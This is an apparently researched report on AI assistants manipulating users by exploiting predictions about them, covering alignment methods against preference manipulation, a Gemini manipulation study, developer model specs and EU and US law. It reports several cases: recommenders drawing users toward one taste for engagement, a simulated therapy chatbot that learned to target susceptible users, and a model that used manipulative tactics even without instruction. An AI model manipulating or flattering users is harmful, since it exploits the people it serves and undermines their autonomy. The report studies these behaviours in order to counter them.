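Without the penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement by drawing users towards a single taste, and served them items that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The penalty prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The high sum in the last row is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalty trained the system to maximize that sum.

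These figures come from the users' true preferences, which a real company would not have. When the researchers trained and judged the systems using only the learned model, that model still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized system was nearly right. An audit based on such a model could therefore overstate the score most for the system that most needs correcting.

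Better data helps less with choosing a baseline. Initial preferences are a poor baseline for anyone who wants to learn, since coming to love opera would count as a problem. A random feed allows some change, but people do not naturally encounter random posts, and an assistant that responded at random would be useless. A developer could instead use an unpersonalized assistant or no assistant as the baseline, and each choice would penalize different changes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless or good changes because nobody can list all the safe ones.

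### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that removes the system's reward for causing change in a "delicate state", but does not penalize change. A person's political beliefs are one example, because it is hard to say which beliefs a system should reward and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them.

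Suppose an assistant can affect whether Nadia books a trip in two ways:

- what the assistant writes → what Nadia knows about the trip → booking
- what the assistant writes → Nadia's mood → booking

Ordinary training rewards the assistant for any booking the customer makes, whatever led to it. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if her mood were what it would have been after some default reply. If *a* is the actual reply, *a*₀ the default reply and *Z* her mood, the reward changes from *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) to *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀)). Suppose her chance of booking is 20% after the default reply. Another reply mentions free cancellation, which raises the chance to 25%, and also makes her feel guilty about letting her friends down, which raises it to 50%. The objective bases the reward on the 25% chance, so the assistant gains nothing from the guilt.

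The assistant may still observe her mood and respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

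The researchers also tested the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even a random recommender caused some, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive protects people only if the system's unintended effects are harmless. If the articles someone finds most interesting also radicalize them, a recommender designed only to interest them will still radicalize them.

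The diagram is harder to draw for real conversations. Learning that a trip is cheap changes both what Nadia knows and how she feels, so someone has to decide what counts as information and what counts as mood. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot measure how much of an effect came through one path. Developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people react, so they again need a good model of the user.

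### When the system can change what people want

Both methods treat the user's preferences before the system's influence as the safer guide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether that is right. In its main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the exposure at −100 now, but it would turn him into a believer who rates it at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposing him three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he would object at the start.

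The obvious remedy is to trust the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice and later loves it, and most people would then side with the later self. The mathematics is identical in both stories, so it cannot show which self should decide. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Five of them differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

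| Whose judgment counts | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Hindsight can be wiser | Rewards winning them over by any means |
| The person's at the start | Ignores later changes of mind | Can lock in early mistakes |
| The person's as they would have become without the system | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping them improve beyond it |
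| That of every self they could become | No self is worse off than without the system | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

The second row resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them. The third row has a less obvious problem. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that served his original wish would encourage him to become a poet and keep him working as one, however miserable he became.

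The other objectives do no better. A developer could forbid all influence on preferences, but that could leave an assistant with little to do. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires somebody to choose it. Training a system to look only one step ahead rules out long campaigns of persuasion, but it can favour clickbait, because the loss of trust only appears later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no best objective for people whose preferences change, though they note that people often help each other acceptably without one.

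### A consistency test

These objectives mostly concern systems that change people, but Nadia's assistant did not cause her dread of Mondays. It waited for the dread and then used it, much as the agent in the ice-cream example uses the short path once it is clear. A path-specific objective would allow the Sunday offer if the reward for bookings stayed the same, and a penalty for changing her preferences might never apply. Neither would stop a shop from charging her more because it had correctly predicted what she would pay.

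A developer can test for this kind of exploitation by asking a model the same question under different user profiles. The tone may change, but the facts, risks and recommendation should stay the same unless something in the profile justifies a difference. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model may adapt its tone and style to context without being asked, but should depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed.

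Suppose Nadia asks whether to put a $1,200 holiday on a credit card that charges 2% a month, and plans to pay it off in 12 equal instalments. Each payment would be about $113, and the interest would come to about $162. An adequate answer gives that cost, points out that the payments would delay her deposit and mentions a cheaper trip. The tester then adds one detail at a time to her profile:

| Added detail | What may change | What should stay the same |
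|---|---|---|
| She likes short, informal answers | Length and tone | The cost, the delay and the cheaper trip |
| Her favourite colour is red | Nothing of substance | The whole recommendation |
| She tends to say yes on Sunday nights | The assistant may suggest waiting a day | The cost and the options |
| She already owes $4,000 on another card | A stronger warning and firmer advice against borrowing | The interest on this holiday |
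| She has enough spare savings for the trip | Advice to pay without borrowing | The cost of using the card |

The last two details justify different advice because they change how the decision would affect her. An allergy should change a recipe, and a retirement date may change the risks of an investment. The detail about Sunday nights may justify protecting her more, but never pressuring her more to buy. A tester should write down which differences would be legitimate before seeing the answers, because it is easy to invent a reason for almost any difference afterwards.

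A model's answers also vary randomly, so one answer per profile is not enough. If a model omits the cheaper trip 5% of the time for one profile and 15% for another, a tester needs about 140 answers per profile for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The test should also vary the day and time, if the assistant has access to them, and include offers the assistant makes unprompted.

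Earlier experiments included informal versions of this test. In the dashboard experiment, changing a user's apparent status removed direct flights from an answer about Hawaii. Jain and colleagues compared advice given with and without a student's profile, and found more agreement when the profile was included. The method's main weakness is that it detects only the cues somebody thinks to vary. The therapy chatbot, for example, learned to target people who liked red, which a tester might not think to check. Swapping real profiles, from people who consent, between otherwise identical questions would cover more of the details a model might have learned to use.

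If a test only compares a model's answers to different users, the model can also pass by treating everyone equally badly. An emotional-support model that gave all kinds of users undeserved reassurance might look consistent. Developers therefore need to check the quality of the answers as well as the differences between them.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested directly for manipulation, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The model was instructed not to deceive one group and to use manipulative tactics on the other. A third group read cards with one-sided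 information instead.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They then chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus that seemed real on their choice. Participants learned at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictional.

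For the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. So a model can manipulate without being told to, but 8.8% is not an estimate for ordinary chats, where the model usually has no hidden position to promote.

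More manipulation did not usually mean more influence:

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions did better on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions did better on three of four measures | More people strengthened an existing view; no other significant difference |
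| Health | Mixed: the version with only a goal did worse than the cards on one measure | More people changed sides |

People's views changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Even so, a developer would have had to measure both tactics and persuasion in the policy experiments to detect the more than threefold difference in how often the model manipulated people and the influence of the model that used fewer manipulative tactics.

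In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. The results in health may have been weak partly because the cards used for comparison worked unusually well there. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects.

The study barely addresses how AI systems could exploit predictions about individuals. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalized manipulation for later research, and their list of tactics does not include waiting for a weak moment or leaving out a cheaper option. Every sentence in Nadia's Sunday offer could be true and polite, and a judge looking for threats or false urgency would find neither.

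### What developers promise

OpenAI has published the most specific rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The spec also barred personalization in OpenAI's own consumer products from overriding any principle ranked above a "guideline", the level that includes most matters of style. OpenAI encouraged companies that build on its models to follow the same limit, but did not require it.

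OpenAI's March 2026 account of its approach also describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise is the closest to the aim of not exploiting predictions, but it does not specify who decides which time is beneficial.

OpenAI has since updated the rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August change that clarifies how a model should respond to false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user's profile contains a mistaken belief. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a larger revision on 29 October grouped the rules under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, respecting human agency and showing care. The revision also added clearer guidance on memory and personalization.

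Anthropic relies more on explanation. It trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company expects explaining the values to work better than leaving the reasons out, but warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. Google DeepMind has mainly contributed a definition of manipulation and a way to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The company reported earlier results from their tests when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

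Rules, explanations and measurements complement each other. Outsiders can point to a violation of a specific rule, an explanation may help a model in cases that no rule covers, and a measurement can show whether the rule or the explanation has worked. A promise about user benefit is hard to check without such a measurement.

OpenAI has published an evaluation for the Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

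| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly did better than GPT-4o. The small differences among the newer models are less informative, partly because the highest-scoring model was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the figures do not reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The overall rates also do not measure manipulation separately. The conversations include no deliberate attempts to trick the model, and they are too short to show how an assistant behaves after a year of learning about someone. None of these models belongs to the current GPT-6 series.

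### Who judges the user's interests

All these methods need some standard for what is good for the user, and immediate approval is a poor one. Users liked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o in its small trial, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to leave them with false beliefs. Asking users later would reveal some regrets, but it would miss the mistakes they never discover and reward a system that had talked them out of their regrets.

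Nadia could set the standard herself in advance, when she is calm. On a Wednesday, she might tell the assistant that she is saving for a flat and does not want offers of credit. This relies on her own judgment at a time when the assistant has little to gain from her mood. But she may later change her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order a burger. The assistant must either overrule what Alice wants now or make her earlier request pointless.

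For everyday decisions, the assistant could mention the earlier goal without enforcing it. It could remind Nadia of the flat, tell her what the loan would cost, and then book the trip if she still wants it. A longer delay may be reasonable when a decision is large and hard to reverse, provided she agreed to it and can cancel it.

In some cases, a developer does not need a complete theory of Nadia's interests. It can train an assistant not to hide a cheaper trip from her or raise a price because she is upset, without deciding whether she ought to travel. Specialists can check advice about medicine or debt against what is known to help, and researchers can track users' savings or health instead of relying on ratings. A company that earns a commission on Nadia's holiday has a financial reason to believe she needed it, so people outside the company should do some of this checking and have access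 to results for different kinds of users.

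## Laws against manipulation and profiling

Outside checks on a company work better when someone has the legal power to demand its records. Suppose Nadia lives in the European Union. A law could restrict the chats the company keeps about her, its conclusion that she gives in on Sunday nights, the offer it sends, or the relationship in which she told it so much. Violations of a law that addresses the influence itself tend to be harder to prove, because the investigator has to show what the influence did.

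### Data and inferences

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. Forecasting when Nadia will accept an offer is therefore profiling, and the company needs a legal basis for it, such as her consent or its own legitimate interests.

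The EU's Court of Justice has mostly treated conclusions about a person as personal data. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, though in 2014 it had decided that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's. A note that Nadia says yes on Sundays is much closer to the examiner's comments than to the legal analysis. In 2022, the Court held that data are sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A company that infers depression from someone's chats therefore probably needs explicit consent or another of the GDPR's narrow exceptions.

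Nadia can ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. These rights work best for a written profile, since an implicit profile may not appear in the stored data. She can also object to direct marketing, and the company must then stop any profiling connected with it. Her right to object to other profiling is weaker, because a company that relies on its legitimate interests can continue if it shows compelling grounds.

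Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for a human review and contest the result. Article 22 might also apply to the Sunday offer, even though the offer influences a decision that Nadia makes herself. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) points out that official guidance treats targeting someone with an advertisement as a possible "decision". Under the guidance, the effect may be significant if the targeting relies on knowledge of the person's vulnerabilities, for example when someone in financial difficulty is shown advertisements for high-interest loans.

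Two later judgments strengthened Article 22. In 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025, it held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes that would loosen some of these rules. Information would count as personal data only for a company that could itself reasonably identify the person. This would change little for Nadia's assistant, which can identify her by her account, but it could exempt firms that receive profiles without names from the rules on personal data. The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

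### Limits on targeted advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. They may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, to profile people for advertising, or show profile-based advertisements to users they know to be minors. The largest platforms must also offer a version of their feed that does not rely on profiling. A separate EU regulation on political advertising lets advertisers target people online only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent.

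The platform rules might not cover Nadia's assistant, for two reasons. A dread of Mondays is not necessarily health data, and a service that answers one person privately may not be an online platform, because platforms spread information to the public. The act's ban on "dark patterns", which are interfaces that mislead or pressure users, also applies only to platforms.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

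Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act applies to chatbots whether or not they are part of a platform. Point (a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Point (b) requires no particular technique, but it covers only systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A chatbot is banned under these points only if it meets every condition of at least one of them.

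| Element | What it requires | The Sunday offer |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, in (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Probably manipulative |
| Vulnerable group, in (b) | Age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Absent, unless Nadia is heavily in debt, for example |
| Distorted behaviour, in both | A substantial effect on what the person does; (a) also requires an impaired ability to make an informed decision | Possible, if she would have refused midweek |
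| Significant harm, in both | Serious physical, psychological or financial harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely | Doubtful for one holiday |

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* contains an example very close to Nadia's, in which a hidden system infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation and contrasts it with a system that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to support them.

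Point (a) covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so the company cannot defend itself just by saying that nobody intended to manipulate Nadia. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques by exploiting human feedback in training, which describes the simulated therapy chatbot well. But the Commission also says that "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. A company could argue that it had filtered its training data and run the standard tests, although these steps did not reliably stop or detect the therapy chatbot's behaviour.

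The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle. Nadia's holiday would cost her about $162 in interest and delay her deposit, which is probably not the kind of harm the legislators had in mind. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible and how many people it affects, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. On that reading, an assistant that cost a million people $162 each would do $162 million of damage and might still be legal under Article 5. If the same assistant kept selling credit to someone who was already over-indebted, the case against it would be much stronger, and point (b) could apply as well.

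### How far the final text answers Cohen

The draft act banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability, and it treated everyone else as able to resist. Cohen argued that the draft missed what is new about AI. A machine-learning system can find the moments when a particular person is tired, anxious or inattentive, even if that person belongs to no group that the law considers vulnerable.

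Point (a) of the final version addresses much of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission's guidelines give personalized manipulation as an example, including messages based on someone's personal data. Under the guidelines, point (a) can also cover weaknesses that point (b) leaves out. The draft covered only physical and psychological harm, but the guidelines include financial harm.

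Point (b) still defines vulnerability by group. The final text added social and economic situations, and the guidelines include temporary ones such as unemployment. But the guidelines exclude loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, so they would presumably exclude Nadia's dread of Mondays too.

Cohen also objected to judging manipulation by its effect on an average person, since these systems get their power from differences between people. The guidelines start from the average member of the targeted group, but let authorities consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly tailored. This is a real concession, but it may not last, because the European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and the Court of Justice has the final say.

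Cohen's own proposal would restrict AI systems that try to change someone's behaviour by using weaknesses they have inferred from that person's data. It would not apply to ordinary shop layouts or general advertising. People could still ask an app to help them drink less, but the company could use what it learned only for that goal. This rule would cover the Sunday offer more easily than Article 5 does. Lawmakers would still have to decide when a preference becomes a weakness. Cohen also recognises that judging each person individually could make a company liable for a lapse of attention it did nothing to cause.

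### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

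The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the assistant and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a travel company built Nadia's assistant on somebody else's model, a national authority would usually be responsible. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

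The first publicly reported steps were not about manipulation of individual users. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The headline of an October Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), also concerns a problem other than manipulation.

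Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains.

A less prominent change lets providers of any AI system use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, but it does not require them to look for such biases. Using this data could help auditors check, for example, whether an assistant treats people with depression worse than others.

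### Consumer law in Europe

EU law on unfair commercial practices has no threshold of significant harm. A misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. A regulator could therefore object to the Sunday offer because it hid the cheaper trip, without showing that anyone suffered serious losses. The average-consumer test is a weakness here too, since most people may not be tempted by a holiday on a Sunday night.

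Authorities have begun to apply this law to chatbots. The Italian Competition Authority investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the NOVA AI chatbot over the risk of false or misleading answers. It closed all three cases without finding an infringement, after accepting commitments from the companies. These cases concerned accuracy, which an investigator can test by asking the chatbot questions. To test whether a chatbot exploits a particular user, an investigator needs that user's profile or a convincing imitation of it.

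The Commission plans to fill some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2024 review of consumer law found problems with dark patterns, addictive design and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

### Unfairness and chatbot laws in the United States

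The United States has no general federal law against manipulation by AI, but the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

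Under the FTC's longstanding policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. On this point, US law could protect Nadia better than the AI Act, since a million losses of $162 would count together. The company would reply that she could easily have avoided the injury by saying no. The FTC could answer that she had no way of knowing why the offer came on Sunday or that the assistant had left out a cheaper trip. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so this protection depends on the agency's priorities.

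About 20 states have general privacy laws. Many let people opt out of targeted advertising and of profiling for important decisions, such as those about credit, housing or jobs. Choosing which holiday offer to show someone does not usually count as such a decision. These laws also tend to define targeted advertising as advertising based on activity on other companies' websites and apps, so the opt-out usually doesn't cover ads that an assistant bases on its own chats. California's law is more helpful on inferences because it expressly counts conclusions about a person's preferences, psychological trends and behaviour as personal information, and the state's attorney general has said that people can ask to see them.

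New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. It also allows people to sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

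These laws could save lives, but they do little to prevent the exploitation of predictions. A companion could identify itself as an AI every three hours and still sell a user a subscription when it predicts they are lonely. The experiments on labels suggest that people are about as easy to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI as when they don't.

Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Because the law requires intent, it probably would not cover a chatbot that learned from its users' ratings to encourage gambling or drug use.

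### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the relationship between companies and their users. Patients tell doctors things that could be used against them, and the law forbids doctors to exploit that information. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty towards their users. He was partly trying to show that US law could limit what these companies do with users' information without violating the companies' freedom of speech, just as it already limits what doctors and lawyers may do with clients' secrets.

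Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies that people trust with their data from processing it or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The assistant could still recommend a holiday and earn a commission, as a travel agent does, but it could not use what Nadia had confided to find the moment when she was least able to refuse. Nobody would have to decide whether doing so bypassed her reason or whether she belonged to a vulnerable group.

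Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to information fiduciary duties in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company that sells advertising can earn more by keeping users online and collecting more data, whereas a doctor does not normally earn more by making patients sicker. Directors of the many large US companies incorporated in Delaware also owe duties to shareholders under that state's law. Khan and Pozen argued that a duty to users strong enough to resolve these conflicts would rule out the companies' main business, while a weaker one would change little. They also feared that the proposal would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing their power.

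Balkin replied that companies must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority. He accepted that some business models would have to change and saw the duty as an addition to competition law. Richards and Hartzog suggested making the general duty more precise with rules on matters such as personalization and influence.

The reply about shareholders is convincing, but the business model is still a problem. An assistant paid by subscription can fulfil a duty of loyalty more easily than one paid for every booking, though it still gains from keeping people subscribed. The proposal to add specific rules is sensible, because judges would otherwise have to decide what is good for Nadia, just as developers do. A rule against using predicted weak moments to sell things would be easier to apply than a general duty to serve her best interests.

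In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) proposes professional ethics rules for AI developers and boards that would review AI systems much as ethics committees review research on human subjects. Her definition of manipulation does not require intent, because many people contribute to a system and often none of them plans its effects. A review board could ask about those effects before release, when users cannot yet complain.

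### Proving what happened

Nadia sees only the offer she gets on Sunday, not what the assistant would have written on Wednesday or to somebody else. Most of the evidence is in the company's records, and which records would settle a case depends on the rule.

| Rule | What an investigator has to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company profiled her without a valid basis or ignored her objection | Stored profile, consent records and processing logs |
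| Limits on targeted advertising | The system used sensitive data or a minor's profile | Inputs to the advertising system |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm | Design documents, experiments and evidence of losses |
| EU consumer law | The practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision | Screenshots and experiments |
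| US unfairness law | Substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid | Experiments, complaints and total losses |
| Duty of loyalty | The company used her data against her interests | Sales targets, commissions and the reason for the timing |

Companies often run experiments that could show an effect on users as a group. Suppose a company takes 10,000 people who its model predicts will be susceptible on Sundays. It sends the offer to a random half on a Sunday and to the rest on a Wednesday. If 450 people book on Sunday and 300 on Wednesday, the timing produced about 150 extra bookings. But nobody can tell which of the 450 would not have booked on a Wednesday. If everyone who would have booked on Wednesday would also have booked on Sunday, the chance that the timing caused any particular Sunday booking is 150/450, or one in three.

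In an ordinary civil claim, Nadia would have to show that the timing more likely than not caused her booking, and a one-in-three chance is too low. Everyone else who booked on Sunday would have the same difficulty, even though the company caused many of the bookings. Rules that apply when a practice is *likely* to distort decisions avoid this problem, because a regulator can rely on the result for the whole group. The AI Act and EU consumer law both work this way, though the AI Act also requires significant harm to be likely.

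A company could respond by not running such experiments or by deleting the results. Regulators could then test the assistant with artificial profiles, but these might lack the cue that triggers its behaviour. Almost any of these laws would work better with a duty to keep records of what the system optimized, which versions of an offer it considered and how different users responded. Those records would be sensitive, since they would show which approach works on whom. Regulators would therefore need access to them under strict limits, and the law would need to bar the company from using them for sales.
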